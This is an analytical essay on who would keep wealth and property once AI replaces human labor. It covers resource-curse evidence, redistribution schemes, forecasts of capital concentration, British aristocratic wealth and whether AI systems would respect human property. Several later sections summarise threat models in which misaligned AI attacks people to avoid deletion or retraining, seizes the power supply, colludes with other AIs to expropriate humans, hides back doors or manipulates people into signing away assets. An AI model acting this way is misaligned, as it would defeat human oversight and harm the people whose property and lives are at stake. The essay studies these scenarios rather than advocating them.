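The effect of resource money seems to depend on the institutions a country already had. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 countries before and after the year their oil discoveries peaked, which usually comes well before production peaks. They compared each country with a weighted mix of others that had looked similar until then but had no such peak. Most ended up less democratic than their comparison, by 8 percent on average. Countries that were already highly democratic, such as India and Colombia, showed no significant change.

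Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Guyana discovered oil more recently, and Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that the huge discovery has not fundamentally transformed its politics in the way the resource curse predicts.

Autocrats with similar resource income have also differed in how well they provided for their people. Laine and Drago quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year. Each country had had one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, as public services expanded rapidly. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's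 small circle kept control of the money.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to build a welfare state. Laine and Drago doubt that this threat would work with advanced AI, because a government could detect most plots and use drones against any uprising. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse. On this evidence, an owner's position depends heavily on how strong a country's institutions are before the AI money arrives, and much less on what its government promises afterward.

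### Whether a state would keep supporting people who do not work

Rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that nearly all of these countries make large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, and that no law of nature prevents this from continuing.

They also describe how such payments could last even if the people receiving them had no economic leverage. Today, when one rich person evades taxes, the others' taxes pay for the courts that force that person to comply. Each keeps paying because the rest would punish anyone who stopped. Robot owners could enforce taxes on each other in the same way, and part of the money could go to everyone else. But a shock or a new deal among the rich could upset the arrangement.

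Pensions are limited evidence that governments will support people whose labor they don't need, because retired people vote in large numbers and the workers who fund pensions expect to grow old themselves. Payments to disabled and destitute people are a better test because those groups have less power. Governments do keep making these payments, but in countries where most voters still work and pay tax.

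The cost of paying citizens might matter less than it does today. If AI made an economy ten times as large, 3 percent of its output would equal 30 percent of today's output. Laine and Drago worry more about competition, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay its citizens could fall behind one that put everything into more AI. How serious this risk is depends on how close the rivalry is, and a 3 percent tax would rarely decide the outcome.

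In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects that a democracy that kept real control over its economy would redistribute a great deal and might confiscate the largest fortunes. If democratic control did not last, support for people without capital would be charity from whoever held power. He thinks voters are unlikely to remain a main source of power once they no longer serve as workers or soldiers.

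If democracy survived, its effect on owners would therefore depend on how much they owned. A family with a house and modest savings would probably receive more than it paid, while a billionaire could lose much of a fortune through laws that a functioning parliament passed and independent courts upheld.

### Five ways to share the income, ranked by control

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the income from AI by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces it. The table uses their ranking and adds a last column showing what a government or a group of owners would have to do to end each arrangement.

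| Arrangement, from least to most control | What citizens control | What it would take to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Donors stop giving |
| Universal basic income: the state pays everyone cash | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies | A new budget |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares for the public | The same votes, over a state that is also a shareholder | A law that redirects the fund's income |
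| Universal basic capital: each person owns shares or other assets | Their own dividends and, with voting shares, their own votes | Taking assets from millions of people |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that their owners can direct, shut down or destroy | Disabling or seizing the switches as well |

Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on philanthropy, but they include it to show how far an arrangement can depend on the goodwill of the rich. A sovereign wealth fund has an advantage over a tax-funded basic income, because a shareholder receives dividends wherever a company moves, while a tax authority may be unable to tax a company that leaves. They also note that the order of these arrangements is not strict, since a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than scattered individual shares would.

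Individual ownership is harder to abolish than a payment, but governments have done it. In 2008 Argentina moved workers' private pension accounts, worth tens of billions of dollars, into the state system and promised the workers state pensions in return. People can also lose their assets by selling them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply. Some proposals therefore restrict sales.

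Kill switches are the only item on the list that would work without a court. Trammell and Ho compare them to a strike, since people who can no longer withhold their labor could withhold their machines instead. In the seizure model, the switches would reduce the share of output that continues after a seizure. If that share fell from 80 percent to 20 percent, seizing would be worth 300, no more than taxing. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that destruction devices in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. A hacker might trigger them, and a government planning a seizure could first outlaw them on safety grounds. Trammell and Ho use the idea mainly to illustrate an extreme case.

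A state could instead hand out cash and let people buy as much capital as they wanted. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might not. People accustomed to living on wages might save too little. Widely spread ownership may protect everyone from domination by the richest, a benefit that individual buyers have no reason to take into account. And a large fund can invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small shareholders.

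In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model a fully automated economy in which income goes increasingly to physical capital such as computers and robots, so only policies that share this income can reduce inequality for long. They favor universal basic capital, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. The two policies may reduce inequality equally well, but Trammell and Ho's ranking puts them at different levels of control; a legislature could cut the basic income in one session.

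### Small owners and large owners

Most of this reasoning concerns people in general, but owners' positions differ. Laine expects those who already hold a great deal of capital when labor-replacing AI arrives to have a lasting advantage, because governments and companies racing to build AI would compete for their money. A person with a house and a few thousand dollars in shares would have little to offer. The state would collect little tax from them and would no longer need their work.

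Neglect may be a greater risk to small owners than open confiscation. Their savings are spread thinly across many people, and seizing those savings would be unpopular while elections still matter. But a government could let the ordinary courts slow down, leave small frauds unpunished or allow inflation to reduce the value of savings. Large investors could pay for private arbitration and their own security, so they would have less reason to complain about the public system.

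Small owners also benefit from institutions that large owners need. A retired teacher's shares and a billion-dollar fund's shares are held in the same depository, and both owners need a register that people trust. This protects small holdings best when they are the same kind of asset as large ones, but it cannot protect them from a law that treats owners differently according to how much they own.

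A government may need a data center without needing its shareholders, so large owners are not necessarily safe just because the state depends on what they own. Foreign owners of copper mines and oil fields lost leverage when local engineers became able to run them. Owners have leverage as long as the asset would soon lose value without them, for example because their company supplies the repairs, the next generation of chips or the improvements to an AI model. AI that could do this work for anyone would weaken that leverage.

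Very large fortunes also attract rulers' attention as rival sources of power. In November 2017 the Saudi government detained scores of princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in a luxury hotel in Riyadh. It released most of them after they agreed to hand over property, companies and cash, which the attorney general valued at more than $100 billion. The detainees were some of the best-connected owners in a state that got most of its revenue from oil, but the people they were connected to had lost power.

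## How owners can keep their assets and still lose their share

Suppose AI comes to do nearly all paid work, but the courts keep working and no ruler seizes anything, so every owner keeps every asset. Owners' shares of total wealth could still change enormously, and two forecasts differ on the direction.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs. But *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that existing owners would end up with a tiny share, even if they owned everything at the start and the transition stayed peaceful.

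### When capital helps workers and when it replaces them

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless redistribution, war or wasteful heirs interrupt it. Rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because he misjudged how capital and labor work together.

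When capital grows faster than the workforce, each extra unit of capital earns less because there are fewer workers to use it, while each worker becomes more valuable. Economists call capital and labor gross complements if the return on capital falls so fast that capital's share of total income shrinks. They are gross substitutes if the return falls slowly enough for capital's share to grow. Trammell and Patel compare gross complements to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls by proportionally more, so their combined income is lower.

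A standard formula shows how much depends on this difference. Let K be capital per worker compared with today, and let s measure how easily capital can replace labor. Capital and labor are complements if s is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If capital earns 40 percent of income today, then:

Capital share = 0.4Kʳ / (0.4Kʳ + 0.6), where r = 1 − 1/s

| Capital per worker | Capital share if s = 0.5 | Capital share if s = 2 |
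|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 40% | 40% |
| 10 times today's | 6% | 68% |
| 100 times today's | 0.7% | 87% |
| 1,000 times today's | 0.07% | 95% |

The two values of s are only illustrations, and the formula holds technology fixed. In practice, inventors kept finding ways for each worker to use more equipment, which helps explain why the capital share in rich countries mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent instead of collapsing.

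The evidence that capital and labor have been complements is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the US economy. They also point out that most inventions save labor, which suggests that labor has been the scarce input. Piketty's main evidence to the contrary was that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when both countries had relatively little capital. Heavy regulation of capital in those years could explain the dip.

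Full automation would make capital and labor substitutes. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is plentiful. Some people might still work, but production would not depend on them. Robots would stay useful however many there were, so the share of income going to their owners would approach 100 percent. If a few important jobs still needed people, spending would shift toward those jobs as everything else became cheap, and labor's share might even rise.

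### Who would pull ahead

Wealth is already much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all Americans held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 once nearly all income came from capital.

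They expect it to rise further, because people hold very different assets. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold. The poorest half own 1 percent, and about half of their wealth is real estate, usually a home.

An ordinary house is poorly placed to gain from automation because it doesn't help anyone build computers, run robots or generate power. Most of its price reflects the building, which ages, and its closeness to other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less. The land itself is often a small part of the price. The median US house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A family could keep living in its house as before while the house became a negligible part of the country's wealth.

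Patience would matter more than it does now. Today, a family that spends its capital can rebuild it by saving from wages, but in a fully automated economy it would have almost no way to do so. Owners who reinvested would keep gaining share, because more capital would no longer lower returns and raise wages. If two equal endowments each earn 30 percent a year, and one spends 5 percentage points of that while the other reinvests everything, the first grows about 87-fold in 20 years and the second about 190-fold. The first then has less than half as much as the second.

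Owners can also lose their share by taking too much or too little risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake on a risky investment to maximize long-run growth. For a bet that is equally likely to triple the stake or lose it, the Kelly stake is a quarter of the investor's money. A win then adds 50 percent and a loss takes away 25 percent, so one of each leaves the investor 12.5 percent ahead. Someone who stakes everything each time will soon have nothing, even though the odds are favorable. Trammell and Patel note that, under simplified conditions, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, provided that everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments.

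Not everyone can buy the same investments. Private companies held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Small new firms account for a significant part of each year's growth, largely by taking customers from older firms. Most outsiders can't invest in these firms at that stage, but large investors can, and they can afford to study a company whose value lies in secret technology. AI might narrow the gap between large and small investors by making such companies easier to value or by pooling small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that AI would close it.

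Founders and early employees currently receive some of the gains from new firms, which creates new fortunes and keeps the biggest investors from capturing everything. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that already have owners.

### Whether early owners would keep their advantage

Rudolf Laine expects early owners to have a permanent advantage, partly because AI would change what money can buy. Today a rich person may be unable to hire the right people. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. AI talent would be easier to buy, because a company can copy it. Anyone with enough computing power could have the best engineer in the world, so talented people without money would lose their main way of beating rich incumbents.

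The blogger Scott Alexander replied that governments might tax this advantage away. Voters who accept large fortunes today, when capitalism still drives growth, might be less generous to rich people who no longer work and perhaps never die. If taxes held the return on capital below the economy's growth rate, old fortunes would steadily shrink as a share of the economy. Alexander thought this fairly likely. He gave less weight to the division of fortunes among many children, another traditional check, because some rich families would not divide theirs.

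Trammell and Patel agree that one obstacle to redistribution would disappear, since the state would no longer need to reward hard work. They recommend a steep tax on capital that rises with wealth, but they expect owners to escape it more easily than they do now. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can leave the existing machines where they are and put all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return. Robot factories would also need no local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere.

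Alexander's reply therefore works only if voters still control their governments and those governments cooperate closely on tax. The first condition is doubtful if states stop depending on voters. Until both are met, owners can't assume that taxes will destroy large fortunes or keep small ones from falling behind.

### Why Millidge expects owners to lose ground

Millidge compares today's owners to the landed aristocrats of Europe before the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital, mainly land, and controlled politics. They lost their dominance within one or two centuries, even though the new industries' need for huge investments should have favored people with capital. He gives five reasons for this loss and expects all of them to apply to AI.

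Owners can lose their share of wealth when new forms of capital earn more than the ones they hold. During industrialization, factories, railways and supply chains offered much higher returns than farmland, and industrialists who had started with far less soon overtook landowners. Experience with farmland was little help in judging the new investments, and moving wealth into them was costly.

Owners would find it hard to protect their share by buying a stake in every company. Index funds hold companies that are already listed, while new companies often produce most of the growth in an economic revolution. Even a specialist investor can't buy into every technology startup in Silicon Valley. Some of the best new businesses also need little outside money. Many early industrialists bought one factory or mine with a small loan and then used the profits to build a large business.

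Newcomers also capture some of the gains because owners don't know what their capital is worth to the people who want to use it. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take nearly all of the surplus as rent. He knew much less about what a cotton mill on the same field could earn. Suppose farming the field brought him £10 a year, and a mill there would earn £100 a year after all costs except rent. He would think £20 was a good rent, and the mill owner would keep £80 to invest in another mill. If AI systems could trade on their own account, they might be in the mill owner's position.

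Fast growth makes these losses add up sooner, because new industries replace old ones more quickly.

Lastly, owners might lose their influence over companies long before they lose their share of them. Managers already know much more about a company than its shareholders do, and someone who holds shares in 500 companies through a fund has little reason to study any one of them. AI managers could widen this gap, because they could be smarter and faster than the people they report to and work in industries that those people barely understand.

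Millidge doesn't expect this to make people poor. He thinks most could live much better than they do now even as their share of the economy shrinks toward zero, which might take decades or even centuries.

### How fast a small leak adds up

Suppose existing owners hold all capital at the start, and in each round of investment 1 percent of their share passes to newcomers. After one round they have 99 percent, after two they have 98.01 percent, and after 69 rounds they have just under half. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so owners lose the same share in less time.

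| Share lost per round | Rounds until half is gone | If a round lasts 5 years | If a round lasts 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 345 years | 34.5 years |
| 5% | 14 | 70 years | 7 years |
| 10% | 7 | 35 years | 3.5 years |
| 50% | 1 | 5 years | 6 months |

Millidge guesses that incumbents captured less than half of the value in the Industrial Revolution and capture less than half today. He offers no data, but if he is right, the actual case is close to the bottom row of the table.

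The example makes the harsh assumption that the owners' whole share is at risk in every round. If newcomers take a cut only of new wealth, the loss depends on how much the economy grows. Suppose owners start with all the wealth, 100, and the economy doubles to 200. If newcomers take 1 percent of the owners' gains, the owners have 199, or 99.5 percent of the total. At that rate the economy would have to double about 138 times before they lost half their share, which is more growth than any sensible forecast includes. If newcomers take 50 percent of the gains, the owners have 150 after the first doubling, or 75 percent of the total. After three doublings their share is down to 42 percent, although they are more than three times as rich as when they started.

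Millidge argues that owners' share must fall rapidly if they capture anything less than 100 percent of the gains. Under this second version of the arithmetic, that claim is too strong, because missing 1 percent of the gains would hardly affect their share. His forecast holds only if owners miss a large part of the gains, and no one knows how much they would miss with AI.

### What happened to Britain's landed families

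Britain industrialized first and kept good records of wealth at death, so it offers a test of both forecasts. Landed aristocrats were still the richest people in the country well after the first factories opened. The duke of Sutherland, who died in 1833, left £1 million in addition to 1.5 million acres. *Golden Dolly*, in the London Review of Books, estimates that he was worth at least £7 million in total. He had also drawn a large income from the Bridgewater Canal, so he owned some of the new kind of capital as well as land.

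*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), by Matthew Bond and Julien Morton, uses the available probate records, which value a dead person's estate, for hereditary peers who died in those years. It reports that peers' average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression of the late 19th century, either in real terms or relative to other people's. It fell seriously only with the Second World War, although new titles for very rich businessmen had hidden an earlier decline among the older families. Average wealth at death was over £20 million in today's money in the early 20th century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. Peers had begun to recover by the 1980s, and their wealth returned to Victorian levels in real terms but not relative to other people's.

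These figures understate peers' wealth because they leave out trusts, where many families kept their estates. They also start about a century after the Industrial Revolution began. Even so, they fit poorly with the idea that industrialists quickly displaced landowners. Peers' wealth did not follow the price of land, which suggests that many had moved money into other investments early.

*Where Is the Middle Class?* (Cummins, 2021) reports that the share of wealth belonging to the top 1 percent in England fell from 73 percent to 20 percent between 1892 and 1992. Much of the aristocracy's relative decline was therefore part of a wider fall among the rich, which also hit industrial fortunes, in a period of wars, high taxes and rising wages. Millidge's comparison works much better for political power, since peers who remained very rich no longer ran the country.

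In England, differences in family wealth lasted for generations. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012* (2014), Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced 21,618 people whose surnames were each shared by no more than 40 people in 1881. They grouped the surnames by wealth at death in 1858–87 and followed the groups for five generations. Each generation kept about 70 to 75 percent of the previous one's lead over the average, measured in logarithms. At a rate of 72 percent, a family with 100 times the average wealth would have children with about 27 times the average, grandchildren with 11 times, and great-great-grandchildren with 3.4 times.

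The richest group started far ahead, with nearly 190 times the average wealth by the same logarithmic measure. People with those surnames who died in 1999–2011 still had 3.6 times the average. Being born into one of these families remained an advantage after more than a century, but almost all of the original lead had gone.

Inheritance taxes seem not to have changed how quickly families lost their wealth. The top rate was about 4 percent for the first generation and averaged 69 percent for those who died between 1960 and 1993, yet wealth persisted about as strongly in both periods. Clark and Cummins's explanation is that families pass on an underlying social status along with their money, and that this status affects how much the next generation accumulates. Comparing individual fathers and children makes persistence look weaker, at 43 to 50 percent, because one person's wealth at death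 also reflects luck.

Britain's experience doesn't settle the dispute, because full automation would remove both forces that reduced old families' share of wealth and forces that helped preserve it. Rising wages let ordinary families accumulate houses and pensions, and founders with little capital built large companies. Old families could use education and connections to rebuild a fortune that an heir had wasted. If earned income disappeared, families that lost their capital would have much less to rebuild with, and those that never had any would have little chance of catching up.

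### Which assumptions decide the outcome

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises. AI replaces all labor, the rich earn higher returns, families can pass wealth down in a stable world, and governments redistribute little. He objects that the essay also relies on four premises it does not state:

- The world goes on supporting human life.
- People continue to own most capital.
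- People control their own decisions and invest sensibly, even when AI systems outmatch them.
- Private property remains secure indefinitely, however large the fortune.

The tax proposals need one more, a human government that can actually collect what it is owed.

Trammell and Patel say they aim to work out what follows from Piketty's model in an automated economy. They make no claims about when AI capable of automating the economy will arrive or how long growth will last afterward. Doubts about a premise don't show that their reasoning is wrong. But Trammell and Patel also claim in the essay's subtitle that Piketty is "probably right about the future", which readers could fairly take as a prediction.

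The most important disagreement is about who would own the new companies. If AI systems did the work of founders but always belonged to people, people as a group would still own everything. Any share that one owner lost would go to another, and the richest and best-connected investors would probably gain. If AI systems could own property themselves, the best investors would soon be AI systems, and the human share could fall as Millidge predicts. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to become important owners but do not consider AI systems as owners. Whether the law lets AI systems own property could therefore matter more to a family fortune than the family's choice of investments, provided that AI systems obey the law.

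Existing owners lose more of their share through the leak Millidge describes if new companies grow without outside money or admit only a few investors, and less if existing owners can buy in early. In Trammell and Patel's account, the richest investors avoid much of this loss because they can invest in private companies, which a fund limited to listed companies can't do.

Both forecasts imply that a saver with a house and an index fund would probably lose share of total wealth, though the saver could still become richer in absolute terms. They differ on whether the lost share would go to wealthier people or to founders and AI systems. They differ more sharply on a very large and patient private fund, whose share Trammell and Patel expect to grow and Millidge expects to shrink.

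## Whether AI systems would respect human property

Property rights protect owners only if those in power respect them, and so far those in power have always been people. If labor-replacing AI also ran companies, police forces and armies, human owners would depend on AI systems to respect their claims. Some writers think these systems would have selfish reasons to do so, even if they cared nothing about people. Others think human claims would soon mean nothing. Nobody can observe such systems yet, so both sides rely on models and history.

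### A law that robots also need

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for relying on law in *Prefer law to values* (2009). Two dozen experts he had met mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, but Hanson thought law mattered more. He argued that people who had to move abroad would look for a country that wanted their skills, sold cheap goods and kept thieves in check, and would be unlikely to consult a survey of its inhabitants' values. Once robots were vastly more capable than people, people would resemble retirees, who have few skills to sell and mainly need their neighbors to respect property. Hanson expected the world to be so rich by then that their savings would buy a comfortable life.

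Robots would have this reason to respect human property only if they keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people. A court that ignored a retiree's deed would then cast doubt on every robot's deed too. If robots had a separate law, they could ignore human deeds without casting doubt on their own.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, begins with the worry that a stronger party seems to gain by taking a person's property whenever the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the person would produce with it. A retiree produces little, so almost all of their protection has to come from the cost of stealing.

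A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that engineers who can make robots obey the law can presumably give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that AI that wanted people to do well would in principle be far better for them than AI that only traded with them. Neither point helps if engineers can't reliably instill any values.

### A game between people and AI

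Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead, and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want. Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. A misaligned AI can foresee this and has a reason to act before the company does.

In their model, people and the AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently removing people's power to interfere. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

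| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

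Threatening the AI with punishment adds nothing, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if people could give up more than 1,000, to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. They could do this if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since honoring it would leave them with less.

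Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that they and humans can trade. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as a vaccine design for some computing time. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a surprise attack would earn, and both can continue trading.

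Even if the two sides can trade, each side's best response to an expected attack is still to attack, so they also have to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems these rights would help by showing that people intend to trade.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less conflict between the two groups today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The groups in these studies were much closer in ability than people and advanced AI might be.

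### How long trade has to stay worthwhile

The figure of 1,667 counts distant exchanges as much as the next one. Salib and Goldstein write that weighting the future less would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than 5,000. For trade to come out ahead, the drop from each exchange to the next must be less than 0.06 percent.

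The more often the two sides trade, the less an AI has to value the future to prefer trade. With 1,000 exchanges a year, it would prefer trade if it valued next year more than about 55 percent as much as this year. With 100 exchanges a year, the threshold would be about 94 percent.

A known end date for trade would threaten cooperation more than impatience would. Just before the last exchange, each side gains more by attacking than by trading, so each has a reason to strike before the other does. Cooperation in the model therefore requires that neither side knows when trade will stop. If everyone could see that human work would be useless to AI in ten years, the two sides could have a reason to attack well before then.

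People could stay useful to AI for a long time if it ran short of something people don't use. An AI that was short of chips, for example, might pay people to maintain its computers, because human workers wouldn't use up any chips. But if it were short of energy, even heating people's houses would use energy it wanted for itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in that position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

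Because war destroys resources, human property has some protection even without trade. In one example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect an average of 40 percent of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that.

Different odds change how much people could keep:

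| Chance that AI wins | Resources a war destroys | What people could keep in a peaceful split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 4% to 24% |
| 99% | 1% | About 1% to 2% |

People now own nearly everything, so in the bottom row, an AI that respected all existing property rights would give up far more than a war would cost it. The cost of war by itself could not protect all existing property from an AI that strong, though two percent of a vastly larger economy could still make people richer than they are today.

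Property rights could also help AI systems buy weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein would grant these rights on the condition that AI systems do not use their wealth to become more dangerous. They would also withhold rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and broad privacy.

### Why AI systems might fear being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, the writer Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would protect human property to protect their own. Assadi does not assume that people would have any work to sell.

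Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose nonfederal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Law and sympathy provide some restraint, but Assadi thinks the states hold back mainly because taking the property would make everyone else wonder who was next. People would then work and invest less, so the states would have less to buy with what they had taken.

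Salib and Goldstein mention a case that fits this reasoning. Portugal's Inquisition took all the assets of the people it convicted, many of them merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent money to a merchant could not recover it after his arrest, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The seizures spread fear beyond their targets, as Assadi would predict, but the Inquisition kept making them because the people who profited did not bear the loss of trade.

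Assadi also cites the collapse of output under War Communism. That case is less relevant to his conclusion, because the Bolsheviks took from the peasants and factories that produced Russia's goods. Taking from people who produce nothing would not reduce output as directly.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, interviewer Daniel Filan pressed Assadi on this point. Filan argued that Alaskans do useful work and are much like other Americans. AI systems, he said, could draw a clear line between AIs that still produce something and people who don't, and take only from those people.

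Assadi replied that AI systems may become useless themselves. Suppose an older model has savings and still does useful work, but newer models do more and it expects to become obsolete. If it helps take property from useless people, it helps establish a rule that newer models could later apply to it. Even a model that would never become obsolete might refrain from taking property, because weaker AI systems could go on strike or destroy the computers they run on.

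Filan noted that a strong AI could seize a weaker one's computers and run more copies of itself on them, an incentive that human conquerors don't have. Assadi answered that an economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, in which case the strong AI would have to replace the ones it had destroyed.

Assadi's argument therefore works only if, after people stop being useful, new models keep displacing old ones, and the old ones own something and care about keeping it. If owners could upgrade old models instead, fewer AI systems would fear becoming useless. He suggests that people might then be upgraded too, but this is much more speculative.

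He also thinks that paying AI systems wages would push companies to solve alignment, since a company would recover its training costs only if the AI chose to hand over its earnings. Filan objected that a company able to produce such AI could probably make it safe in other ways. Assadi expects the first AI systems to be fairly easy to align but thinks later ones could drift out of alignment, and he wants property law to protect people by then.

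### Where Assadi expects the argument to fail

Assadi names three cases in which AI systems could take human property without endangering their own, including one in which a single AI becomes far stronger than everyone else. That AI would have no other AI to frighten and would not need the existing economy.

How likely that is depends on how fast AI improves itself. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth model this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, AI that does its own research improves faster and faster, while below 1 its improvement slows down. Assadi estimates about a 50 percent chance that r has recently been above 1, but only a 5 to 10 percent chance of an explosion driven by software alone, because AI would have to work with a fixed supply of chips and generate its own data.

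Part of his case for a slow transition was that leading AI models could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. He wrote this around the start of 2026. AI agents have since become much more capable, so this evidence is now weaker. The limits on chips and data are a better reason to expect a slower transition.

The second case is a group of AI systems that coordinate almost perfectly. They could agree to take property from people but not from each other, so none would fear being next. Assadi doubts that they could trust such a deal, because each would have a reason to hide its strength and none could easily guarantee how it would act later. They might build a shared AI to enforce the agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

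AI systems might coordinate much better than people, though not perfectly, and still not take their property. Assadi compares them to Amazon, which is far better organized than someone selling ice cream on a beach but does not rob the seller. However, Amazon is subject to courts and police it does not control, which the comparison leaves out.

Filan suggested the way people treat animals as a closer analogy for how AI might treat people. Assadi answered that people can't make an ant understand an offer, whereas AI could easily explain one to a person. But pigs plainly want to stay alive, and people kill them anyway. Assadi said that pigs aren't part of any mutual rule against killing, and that most people have never considered that AI might one day treat people the way people treat pigs.

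In the third case, AI systems protect only each other's property, simply because they are all AI. Assadi thinks mixed alliances of people and AI systems are at least as likely, especially if both have worked in the same companies for years. Denying AI systems any rights would make the division between AI and people more obvious, and he notes that slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people.

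Others must also find out about a theft before they can fear being next. In the most extravagant forecasts, people own whole galaxies, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that news of one galaxy's conquest could take millions of years to reach its neighbors.

### Why title might count for nothing

*On owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that people with power already ignore, and argues that these rights have always depended on force. For example, the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they could. The post argues that an AI much smarter than people would have little reason to hand the universe over to them instead of using it for its own purposes.

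Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point. Yudkowsky wrote that expecting a superintelligence to care about legal title is like writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

AI systems that traded with each other might have a use for property law. *On owning galaxies* grants that many AI systems could do better by respecting each other's claims than by fighting, but argues that people would not be parties to that arrangement, any more than dogs that mark trees are parties to human contracts. Mowshowitz likewise expects AI systems to take human property while respecting each other's, and says this has commonly happened to groups that held much of the wealth but little power.

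He gives no examples, but the Norman Conquest is one. The Normans took almost all English land and then recorded their own titles to it in Domesday Book. Edward I could confiscate the wealth of England's Jews without making Christian landowners fear for their estates. Owners feel threatened by a seizure when they think the same rule could apply to them, and a visible difference between them and the victims can reassure them. AI systems and people would differ more visibly than Normans and English did.

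People might keep little of their property even if AI systems honored contracts. *On owning galaxies* argues that a vastly smarter trading partner could find a legally binding way to get people to sign away everything they own. Courts can cancel contracts obtained by fraud, and owners could ask their own AI for advice, but both protections require AI that people can trust.

### India, the Cherokee and Tasmania

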